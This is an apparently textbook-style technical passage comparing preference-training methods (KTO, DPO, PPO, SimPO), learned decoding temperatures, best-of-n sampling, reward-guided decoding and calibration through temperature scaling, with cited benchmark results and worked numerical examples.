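The loss falls when a response rated thumbs-up becomes more probable or one rated thumbs-down becomes less probable. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If training makes liked responses more probable through a crude change that also moves the policy far from the reference model overall, z₀ rises too and cancels some of the gain. Computing z₀ exactly would require constant sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues approximate it by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

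The hyperparameters λ_D and λ_U weight the desirable and undesirable examples, which is useful because feedback from users is rarely balanced. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the total weight of the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. If there is one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs and λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15.

The loss flattens at both ends, so a label that strongly contradicts the current policy has almost no effect. This gives some protection against accidental clicks, but also ignores a few correct labels that would help the model most. It protects much less against sincere praise for unsafe answers. Separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also don't hold the prompt fixed, as paired comparisons do, so a thumbs-down may reflect a hard question as much as a bad answer.

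KTO did surprisingly well in the original tests, despite its weaker training signal. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a large set of language-model judgements, and split each pair into one desirable and one undesirable response for KTO. On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, the model scored 39.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO. On three other benchmarks, KTO's lead over DPO ranged from 0.4 to 8.5 points.

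They also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, keeping only one response per prompt for KTO so that no pairs remained. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's target answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, but KTO used 72 per cent less data. Neither experiment used real thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a deployed product, where differences in who rates responses, and which ones they rate, would add distortions.

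### Comparisons on the same feedback

Early results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve the starting model, which suggests that the rejected summaries contained much of the useful information.

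*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods more thoroughly and found the opposite ranking. The researchers started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. They trained it separately with DPO and PPO on the same comparisons, using five datasets in turn, and averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

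| Preference data | Source of the judgements | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on web posts | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Volunteers comparing chatbots | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points. It did better on reasoning, coding and safety, but trailed by 2.5 points on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. Among models trained with DPO, the gap between the best and worst datasets was 6.3 points. Training on the Chatbot Arena judgements with DPO left the model worse than it was without preference training, because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3. With PPO, the safety score fell to 79.4. Based on these results, improving the feedback is probably a better first step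 than choosing between the two methods.

Later reviews mostly agree that PPO performs slightly better than DPO but is more demanding to train. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) concludes that PPO is generally better at matching human preferences but needs extra techniques, such as very large batches, to work well. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) estimates PPO's training cost at four to eight times DPO's. It argues that DPO suffices when the comparisons are varied and of high quality, while PPO helps when the model must explore responses that the data do not cover. This is a sensible explanation, since PPO tests its own new responses and DPO doesn't. But the review also cites Ivison and colleagues as showing that DPO can match PPO on high-quality data, whereas in their results PPO led by 1.2 points on the best dataset.

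The same review recommends SimPO as the default for most developers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the length of the response. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gives reason to doubt any such default. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K problems, with these results for two of the sizes:

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
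|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| A form of GRPO | 58.0% | Not run |

SimPO went from last to first among the trained models. Li also tested 20 versions of DPO on the smaller model, and none beat the original by a statistically significant margin. Five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but were within 0.54 points of each other on the harder MATH problems.

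These results are weak evidence about human feedback itself. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the problems, while supervised fine-tuning used reference solutions, so the methods learned from different material. Formatting also accounts for part of the differences. At 7 billion parameters, the supervised model lost 3.9 points on answers that the marking program's strict mode could not read. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a ranking of methods on a small model will hold for a large one.

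Developers usually apply DPO after supervised fine-tuning, so it is often useful to compare a model trained with both stages to one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Adding DPO does not always help much. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) makes this comparison for several teams that each built their own training data. One team's model with DPO won 12 per cent of comparisons against the version without it, lost 10 per cent and mostly tied, on 50 of the team's own prompts. Another team's model with DPO won 40 per cent and lost 22 per cent on 100 prompts from other teams.

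DPO seems to help little when the dataset is very small. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets and measured how closely the sonnets matched reference texts. DPO added at most 0.28 points to a score of around 41. The largest dataset, with 325 pairs, gave no improvement, perhaps because the pairs came from only 65 prompts.

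Developers still use DPO and its relatives widely. Lambert describes them as "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled studies, but he recommends that most people start with them because they are simple and the data usually matter more than the choice of algorithm. He also expects investment in reinforcement learning for reasoning models to pull preference training back toward reinforcement learning.

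### What counts as RLHF

People disagree about whether these methods count as "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF). In the narrow usage, RLHF means reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human judgements, as in InstructGPT. This reserves the name for a process in which the model generates new responses during training and can discover ones that exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues accordingly describe DPO as "RL-free".

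The broad usage includes DPO because it starts from the same objective and, under the conditions above, has the same optimum. Ivison and colleagues call DPO an "offline RL approach", meaning it learns from responses collected beforehand.

Supervised fine-tuning on highly rated outputs, which OpenAI used to train its older model text-davinci-002, is a harder case. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* describes a similar procedure, in which a reward model filters the outputs before fine-tuning, as using an "offline RL objective". The mathematics partly supports this description. In the example, one supervised step on B changes the logits of A, B and C in the proportions −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. Multiplying these by 0.3, the chance of drawing B, gives −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03, which is exactly the policy gradient for a reward of 1 for B and 0 for the rest.

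Training on preferred outputs matches reinforcement learning only while the samples come from the current policy and the reward has just two values. Continuing to train on the same old samples, or keeping only the highest-scoring samples when scores are graded, is closer to imitation. Repeating the cycle of sampling, rating and fine-tuning moves the method back towards reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on answers that people wrote falls outside both usages because nobody has judged an output of the model.

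Lambert treats RLHF as one part of "preference fine-tuning", but acknowledges that in everyday use the term covers several overlapping methods. Ivison and colleagues prefer "learning from preferences" because some of these methods involve no reinforcement learning and some involve no human feedback. For example, Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took the chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, so the larger model's answer counted as preferred without a person comparing the two.

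## Choosing temperature and decoding settings from feedback

Reinforcement learning, DPO and supervised fine-tuning all use feedback to change the language model's weights. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and use feedback to choose decoding settings, such as temperature and top-p. Or they can generate several responses and let a judge pick one.

### Comparing fixed temperatures

The simplest method is a sweep. The developer generates responses to the same prompts at several temperatures, has people or a reward model judge them, and keeps the temperature that does best. In the example with responses A, B and C, where people prefer B, the probabilities are:

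| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 3.9 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

Above 3.9, B's probability falls back towards one third. No temperature lifts it above about 0.34, or above A's.

If the judges reward only B, the sweep will select a temperature of 3.9. B's share of responses then rises by 4 percentage points, while the share of C, originally the least likely response, rises from 10 per cent to 26 per cent. If the judges also subtract a point for every C, the best temperature is about 0.8. The best temperature therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule, even when everyone agrees that B is the best response.

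A sweep also needs many judgements because the differences are small. A developer would need about 1,500 judged responses at each temperature for the gap between B's 30 per cent at T = 1 and its 33 per cent at T = 2 to be twice the standard error.

Temperature preserves the probability ranking of tokens at each step, but it can change the ranking of longer responses because the system applies it separately at each step. Suppose a response starts with X (probability 0.6) or Y (0.4). Y has only one ending, while X has two, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 1, the Y response is the most probable at 0.40, and the more likely X response has 0.36. At T = 0.5, that X response rises to 0.48 and the Y response drops to 0.31. A temperature sweep on real text can therefore change which response is most likely, but the developer can't choose which response it favours.

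Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, tested four temperatures on 245 simulated social interactions in which a model tries to achieve goals through conversation. With the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the goal-completion score was 0.754 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.780 at 0.7, 0.769 at 1.0 and 0.699 at 1.5. Moving between the middle temperatures changed the outcome of 16 to 17 per cent of individual goals. Kong and Lin take this as evidence that different interactions need different temperatures, but some of those outcomes would probably have changed on a second run at the same temperature. Picking temperatures at random scored 0.770, better than three of the four fixed values.

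The case for varying the temperature is clearer across tasks. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The End of Manual Decoding*, searched in steps of 0.1 for the settings that gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the most correct answers. The best settings were a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.9 on one set of competition mathematics problems, but 0.3 and 0.6 on a set of difficult science questions. They tuned the settings on the test questions, so the model's scores with these settings are higher than a developer could expect on new questions. A general-purpose assistant receives both kinds of question and many others, so any single setting is a compromise.

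### Learning temperatures from preference pairs

Alternatively, a small network can choose the temperature. In *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) added a three-layer network to Llama 3.0-8B-Instruct and froze the language model's own weights. The network takes the language model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits, and outputs a probability for each temperature on a fixed list. The system normally uses the most probable temperature.

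The team built two versions of the module. The sequence-level version runs once, at the end of the prompt, and sets one temperature for the whole response. The token-level version chooses a temperature before every token.

Training needs examples of good and bad temperatures, and nobody can label those directly. The team instead drew 16 responses to each prompt, using temperatures sampled from the module, which at first gave every option a roughly equal chance. A judge scored the responses. The temperature behind the best response became the chosen one, τ_c, and the temperature behind the worst became the rejected one, τ_r. The module then learned from the following loss:

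loss = −log σ( β log P(τ_c) − β log P(τ_r) )

This is the DPO loss with temperatures in place of responses. The reference gives every temperature the same probability, so the reference probabilities cancel. For the token-level module, P(τ) is the product of the probabilities of all the temperatures used in the response.

Suppose the module in the A, B, C example can choose only T = 0.5 or T = 2. The system draws one response at each temperature and keeps only pairs in which exactly one response is B. The response drawn at T = 2 wins about 67 per cent of these pairs. With β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the module gives T = 2 a probability of 0.81. The system would then always use T = 2, and B would appear a third of the time. Training the module finds the better setting, but it can't make B more frequent than a sweep could.

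That loss has a weakness, which is that a good response may have come from a poor temperature by luck. Dhuliawala and colleagues also derive a version that ignores which temperature the system used. It applies the DPO loss to the words, with each word's probability averaged over the available temperatures:

P′(y_t) = Σ_τ P(y_t | τ) P(τ)

This credits every temperature that would have made the chosen words likely. A third version adds the usual DPO terms for the words to the temperature loss, so a developer could retrain the language model at the same time. The main experiments used the first loss because it is the simplest.

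### What the learned temperatures achieved

The training set had 4,000 prompts: 2,000 general instructions from UltraFeedback, 1,000 GSM8K mathematics problems and 1,000 requests for short stories. The module had six temperature options, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, where 0 means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. ArmoRM, a reward model, scored the general responses and the stories, and the mathematics answers were checked against answer keys, so people did not judge any of the responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each module won against each fixed temperature.

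| Fixed temperature | UltraFeedback, sequence | UltraFeedback, token | Stories, sequence | Stories, token | GSM8K, sequence | GSM8K, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 53.1 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 54.4 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.2 | 53.4 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| 0.4 | 50.8 | 48.8 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 51.1 | 50.1 |
| 0.6 | 52.2 | 49.6 | 56.7 | 52.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| 0.8 | 52.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 50.5 |
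| 1.0 | 54.9 | 52.8 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 51.8 | 51.6 |

The sequence-level module beat every fixed temperature on all three tasks, but often narrowly. On UltraFeedback it won 51 to 55 per cent of comparisons. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so its lead over a fixed temperature of 0.4 could easily be chance. The token-level module lost to four of the six fixed temperatures on UltraFeedback. Averaged over the three tasks, it still beat all six, winning 50.3 to 51.4 per cent of comparisons. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that these tasks may not need token-level control, and that a single temperature per sequence is easier to learn from so few examples.

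ArmoRM also created the training pairs for UltraFeedback and the stories, so these win rates measure how well the module learned ArmoRM's preferences. Human judges might see a smaller gain or none.

The sequence-level module set sensible temperatures, which were low for mathematics, high for stories and widely varied for general instructions. It used 0 for a request to name the capital of Guinea-Bissau and 1.0 for a request to write a story about a bitter rivalry.

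In a separate comparison on GSM8K, the sequence-level module scored 81.59 per cent, the same as greedy decoding, which was the best fixed setting. Fixed temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 scored 79.15 and 78.32 per cent. The module had therefore learned to avoid randomness where it lowered accuracy, but it had not made the model better at mathematics.

Another version of the module was trained only on the temperatures that produced the best responses, and scored 78.92 per cent. High temperatures were the most common among these responses whatever the task, probably because they produce more varied responses, and so more of both the best and the worst. Without rejected responses for comparison, the module cannot learn that a temperature often fails.

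The reason for setting temperature token by token was clearer in a test that combined a strict rule with creative writing. The team asked for stories in which every sentence begins with a word starting with "Ab". The token-level module used an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the others. Against a fixed temperature of 1.0, it won 88 per cent of comparisons on how well the stories followed the rule, but only 32 per cent on ArmoRM's score for the stories themselves. The module looks better overall only because the judging procedure gives priority to following the rule.

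### Training on text prediction, correctness or scenario labels

Wang and colleagues train a comparable module by ordinary next-token prediction. Their system, AutoDeco, adds two small networks to a frozen language model. At every token, one chooses the temperature and the other chooses top-p. For the training text, the team had the base models generate solutions to mathematics problems, then filtered the solutions by rejection sampling. The networks learn to choose settings that maximize the probability of the next token in these solutions. Any check on the answers affects only which solutions enter the training set.

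Top-p's sharp cut-off provides no gradient, so AutoDeco uses a gradual cut-off during training. The system ranks tokens from most to least probable and calculates c, the cumulative probability up to and including each token. If c exceeds the top-p threshold p, the system multiplies that token's probability by exp(−α(c − p)). It then rescales the distribution. A larger α makes the cut-off steeper.

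Training on text prediction can favour extreme temperatures. In the A, B, C example, if the next token in the training text is A, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. If it is B, the loss is lowest at about 3.9, and if it is C, the loss keeps falling as the temperature rises. The model already ranks most tokens in the training text first, and these tokens push the module to predict temperatures near zero. Wang and colleagues therefore ignore a random share of these top-ranked tokens, for instance 60 per cent, and give less weight to tokens to which the model assigned a very low probability. The same kind of loss can also be used to fit a temperature for calibration, which aims to correct the model's confidence.

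On four sets of competition mathematics, AutoDeco raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy from 42.6 to 46.1 per cent, compared with sampling at T = 1 without a top-p limit. It raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average only from 56.1 to 56.5. It also helped on science questions, coding and general instructions, though it was trained only on mathematics. Its results were within about a point of those from the sweep, which tuned fixed settings on the test questions. That is impressive because AutoDeco had no access to those questions, but it also suggests that changing the settings at every token adds little to a good fixed choice for each task.

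With some extra training, AutoDeco can also respond to a user's requests. Asking for less varied answers lowered the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, with a drop on 99 of 100 test questions. When Wang and colleagues asked for no randomness at all, the temperature fell only modestly.

*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IntroLLM, a system that trains a temperature module and the language model's weights together. It uses GRPO on mathematics problems, with correct answers as the training signal. Before each token, the module determines whether to change the temperature and, if so, draws a new value. Training alternates between updating the language model with the recorded temperatures held fixed and updating the module with the recorded tokens held fixed. Both updates use the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces the temperatures as well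 as the tokens.

With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, IntroLLM averaged 40.9 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with at most 39.6 per cent for the same training at a fixed temperature. Because IntroLLM also changes the weights, this comparison can't separate the effect of better temperatures when answering from that of more useful examples during training.

*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) deals only with training. Its method, TAMPO, keeps a running estimate of each temperature's advantage while GRPO trains a model on mathematics, and discards these estimates when training ends. The reported accuracy gain over the best fixed temperature averaged 1.9 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues tested TAMPO on two Qwen3 models and found the opposite. On the larger model, it scored 38.8 per cent, against 39.6 per cent for the best fixed temperature.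 TAMPO's benefit may depend on the starting model or the range of temperatures available.

Kong and Lin's own method, Scenario-Actor, learns to recognise situations, but the researchers set the temperature for each one by hand. GPT-4o labelled each of about 37,000 prompts with one of nine scenarios, and a small network learned to place similar scenarios close together. The temperatures range from 0.30 for "rigorous" to 1.50 for "playful", and the system takes a weighted average of them for each new prompt. It scored 0.802 on the social interactions, but its lead over a fixed temperature of 0.7 was not statistically significant. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions judged by a language model, it won 30.0 per cent of comparisons, against 25.7 per cent for the best fixed temperature. It did worse than greedy decoding on GSM8K.

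None of these four methods learns temperatures from people's preferences. Kong and Lin left Adaptive Decoding out of their comparison because reproducing it would have required them to make too many design choices themselves, so it remains unclear whether temperatures learned from preference pairs are better than hand-set ones.

### Models that fix their own sampling settings

Customers of several current models can't run a temperature sweep. Claude Opus 5 returns an error when a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Claude Fable 5.1 does the same for temperature and top-p, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a common interface to many companies' models. OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature, according to the same documentation.

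OpenAI and Anthropic offer an "effort" setting instead of temperature. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max, and Anthropic has the same five. On Anthropic's models, the setting mainly controls how much the model reasons before it answers, so it doesn't replace temperature. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, one developer says the temperature setting is missing because GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and another replies that this isn't a valid reason to remove it.

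The companies can still change the temperature. An outsider who receives the error message learns only that customers cannot change the setting, not how the company chose it.

### Best-of-n sampling

A customer with no control over temperature can still ask for several responses and keep the best. This is best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their study of over-optimisation. A person can pick the best response, but usually a reward model does.

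In the A, B, C example, a perfect judge returns B whenever it is among the responses. The chance that all n draws miss B is 0.7ⁿ, so the chance of returning B is

1 − 0.7ⁿ

This is 0.51 for two draws, 0.76 for four and 0.97 for ten. Two draws are enough to make B more likely than A, which no temperature can do.

If the judge picks at random whenever B is missing from the four responses, best-of-4 returns A, B and C with probabilities of 0.206, 0.760 and 0.034. These match the reinforcement-learning optimum with β = 0.5 to three decimal places. The match at these values is a coincidence, but when the reward has only two values, every n corresponds to some β. Best-of-n can therefore have the same effect on users as retraining, without changing the weights. Whether that counts as a policy update depends on the definition.

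*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is never more than

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula comes from an idealised case in which every response has its own score and no single response is at all likely. Rank the responses by score and let u be the share that score below a given one. A single draw has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 draws must all fall below it. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density:

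KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

since the average of log u under the new density is −1/n.

For n = 4 the bound is 0.64, while the true divergence in the example is 0.45. The divergence is lower because choosing between two responses that are both B changes nothing. At n = 1,000 the bound is only 5.9. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.69 to the bound but doubles the compute needed to generate responses, so moving far from the original model takes a very large amount of compute.

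The judge's errors matter more as n grows. With the flawed reward model from the earlier example, which wrongly ranks C above B, best-of-n returns C whenever C appears:

| n | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

B does best with four draws. From 12 draws upwards, the user would be better off with a single response and no judge.

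One way to limit this is to make the choice less strict. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a method that draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is a hyperparameter. As n grows, the method's output distribution approaches the reinforcement-learning optimum, with λ in place of β, and the KL divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With λ = 0.5 and a perfect judge, four draws return B 61 per cent of the time. More draws raise this towards a limit of 76 per cent, whereas ordinary best-of-n approaches 100. With the flawed judge, λ would also keep C's share from approaching 100 per cent, though it wouldn't correct the judge's mistake.

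The best temperature also depends on whether a judge will choose among several responses. Greedy decoding produces the same response every time, so best-of-n has no effect. With a perfect judge, best-of-4 returns B 58 per cent of the time at T = 0.5 and 80 per cent at T = 2. A developer who chose the temperature by judging single responses may need to choose it again before adding best-of-n.

Dhuliawala and colleagues found a small effect of this kind with majority voting, which returns the most common of several answers and needs no judge. On GSM8K, a token-level module that could choose temperatures up to 1.2 scored 80.5 per cent with one response, below the 81.6 per cent of the best fixed temperature. With a vote among eight responses, the module scored 87.95 per cent and the best fixed temperature 87.46 per cent, a difference of about six problems out of 1,319.

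### Guiding the response while it is being written

Best-of-n generates every response in full before the judge sees any of them. Reward-guided decoding applies the scores during generation. At each step, the system makes a token more likely if it is expected to lead to a high-scoring response:

p(token) ∝ π_ref(token | text so far) · exp( V(text so far + token) / β )

Here V predicts the reward r from an unfinished response s. The ideal predictor is V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β)], where E averages over all the ways the reference model might finish s. With that predictor, choosing one token at a time reproduces the reinforcement-learning optimum exactly, and a developer can change β without retraining the language model.

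Real systems have only an estimate of V. A reward model trained on finished responses may misjudge unfinished ones, and scoring many possible tokens at every step is slow. Blockwise best-of-n needs fewer scores because it draws several versions of the next short passage, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward and continues from there. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* credits the method to Mudgal and colleagues and notes that it generally achieves a similar balance between reward and KL divergence to ordinary best-of-n, with an n about ten times smaller.

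## Adjusting how confident a model is

Decoding settings, best-of-n sampling and guided decoding all affect which response a user receives. A developer can also keep the response and correct how confident the system appears to be in it, by comparing that confidence with how often the system is right.

### Measuring calibration

A system is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

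P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

No finite test can check every value of p. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 of them, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

where n is the number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, and acc_m and conf_m are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 42 of them right, which is 70 per cent. It gives another 40 answers with 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60 per cent. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12.

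A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence scores are useful. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time can reach an ECE of zero by attaching "70 per cent" to every answer, and its users still won't know which answers to check. Many papers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

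### Three meanings of confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for three different properties of a reply, and they need different feedback to correct them.

| Kind of confidence | Example | Feedback that can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.67 | Labels of right and wrong |
| A probability stated in words | The reply includes "I am 90 per cent sure" | Labels of right and wrong |
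| An assertive tone | "It's definitely Canberra" | Labels of right and wrong, plus evidence of how people interpret the wording |

Token probabilities are easy to interpret when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. In open-ended text, the probability of one answer is split among many wordings, so researchers may draw several responses, group those with the same meaning and treat each group's share as the confidence. When a model reasons at length before answering, the reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the final tokens are almost certain even if the reasoning was poor. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36 for a model with 63 per cent accuracy when these token probabilities were used as its confidence.

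A model generates a stated probability as ordinary text, so it need not match the probabilities of the answer's tokens. How confident the wording sounds can differ from both. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models used expressions of certainty more often than hedges even at the highest sampling temperature. It also found that wording affects whether people rely on an answer. They did so about 86 per cent of the time when the wording was plain, 89 per cent when it expressed certainty and 10 per cent when it contained a hedge.

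Preference labels record which responses people liked, so they are a poor substitute for labels of correctness. In the example with responses A, B and C, reinforcement learning with β = 0.5 raised B's probability from 0.3 to 0.76 because people preferred it. If a check found that 30 per cent of responses like B were correct, the original probability would have been the calibrated one. A thumbs-down can serve as a label of "wrong" only if the user checked the answer and clicked because it was wrong.

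### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for token probabilities uses the same formula as sampling temperature, but a developer chooses T to match confidence to accuracy, whatever its effect on the quality of the text. The developer takes held-out questions with known answers, computes the model's logits and finds the T that minimises

loss(T) = −(1/n) Σ log p_T(correct answer)

where p_T is the probability at temperature T.

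Suppose a model answers two-option questions and always gives its leading option a probability of 0.9, but is right only 70 per cent of the time. Its log-odds are log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, and the log-odds that match its accuracy are log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Dividing the logits by the temperature T divides the log-odds by T, so the right value of T is 2.20/0.85, or about 2.6. The probability then falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and the loss from 0.76 to 0.61.

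In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that at the best T, the actual loss equals the average loss that the model's own probabilities imply. In the example, the probabilities imply a loss of 0.33 before the correction, less than half the actual loss. After the correction, both are 0.61. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that the loss has a single minimum as long as the model's leading answer is wrong at least once in the held-out set. If every leading answer is right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the correction pushes confidence towards 100 per cent.

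A very small set can give an unreliable T even when it contains some errors. With 100 labelled answers, the standard error of the 70 per cent accuracy is about 4.6 points. T would be about 2.0 if accuracy were one standard error higher, and about 3.4 if it were one standard error lower.

Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of the answers to a question, so a system that always returns its top-ranked answer stays equally accurate. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits guarantees this. The method adjusts only one number, but it often works well. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used it to reduce one network's ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out data and raised the ECE to 25.5 per cent.

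A developer can choose the answer first and use the calibrated temperature only to calculate the confidence to report. This is better than sampling at that temperature. In the two-option example, always returning the leading option gives 70 per cent accuracy, while sampling gives 66 per cent at T = 1 and 58 per cent at the calibrated temperature, T = 2.6.

### Where one temperature fails

Suppose half of the questions in the example are about geography, where the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and half are about law, where it is right 50 per cent of the time. The model is 90 per cent confident on both subjects. A temperature of 2.6 lowers its confidence to 70 per cent on both, which is 20 points too low for geography and 20 points too high for law. The ECE over all the questions is still zero, because both subjects fall into the same bin and their errors cancel.

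The same problem arises when a developer fits T on one kind of question and users ask another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted T either on similar questions or on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table gives the ECE.

| Model | No correction | T fitted on Alpaca | T fitted on similar questions |
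|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A single temperature fitted on data matching the test questions brought every model's calibration error below 0.06, but fitting it on Alpaca left two of the four models worse calibrated than they were without correction. A general-purpose assistant answers questions of every kind, so its developer can't count on having matching data.

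Temperature scaling cannot correct every calibration error. With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25 per cent, so no temperature can calibrate a model that is right only 20 per cent of the time.

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a module to predict a temperature for each token, because RLHF shifts calibration by different amounts. They report that this improved calibration by 10 to 50 per cent over earlier methods on three benchmarks. The module resembles those that choose sampling temperatures, but its purpose is to correct the probabilities.

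### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plotted the model's calibration before and after post-training, and later papers regularly cite it as evidence that post-training makes models overconfident. A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several independent tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

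The formula for the reinforcement-learning optimum suggests why one temperature can undo so much of the overconfidence. Suppose a calibrated model gives its leading option a probability of 70 per cent on many two-option questions, so that option is right on 70 per cent of them. Suppose also that training rewards each correct answer with 1, and that the model cannot distinguish the questions it gets wrong from the others. The average reward is then 0.7 for the leading option and 0.3 for the other, so the optimum multiplies the odds of the leading option by exp(0.4/β). With β = 0.3, the model's confidence rises to 90 per cent, while its accuracy on new questions of this kind stays at 70 per cent.

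A temperature of about 2.6 undoes that change. The same temperature works for questions on which the model started at 60 per cent, and those on which it started at 90 per cent need about 2.2, so a single value comes close to correcting all of them. The value of β here is arbitrary, and the 2022 model learned from preferences, so the similarity to 2.5 is only illustrative. If training reverses the order of the answers, as people's preference for B did, no temperature can restore it.

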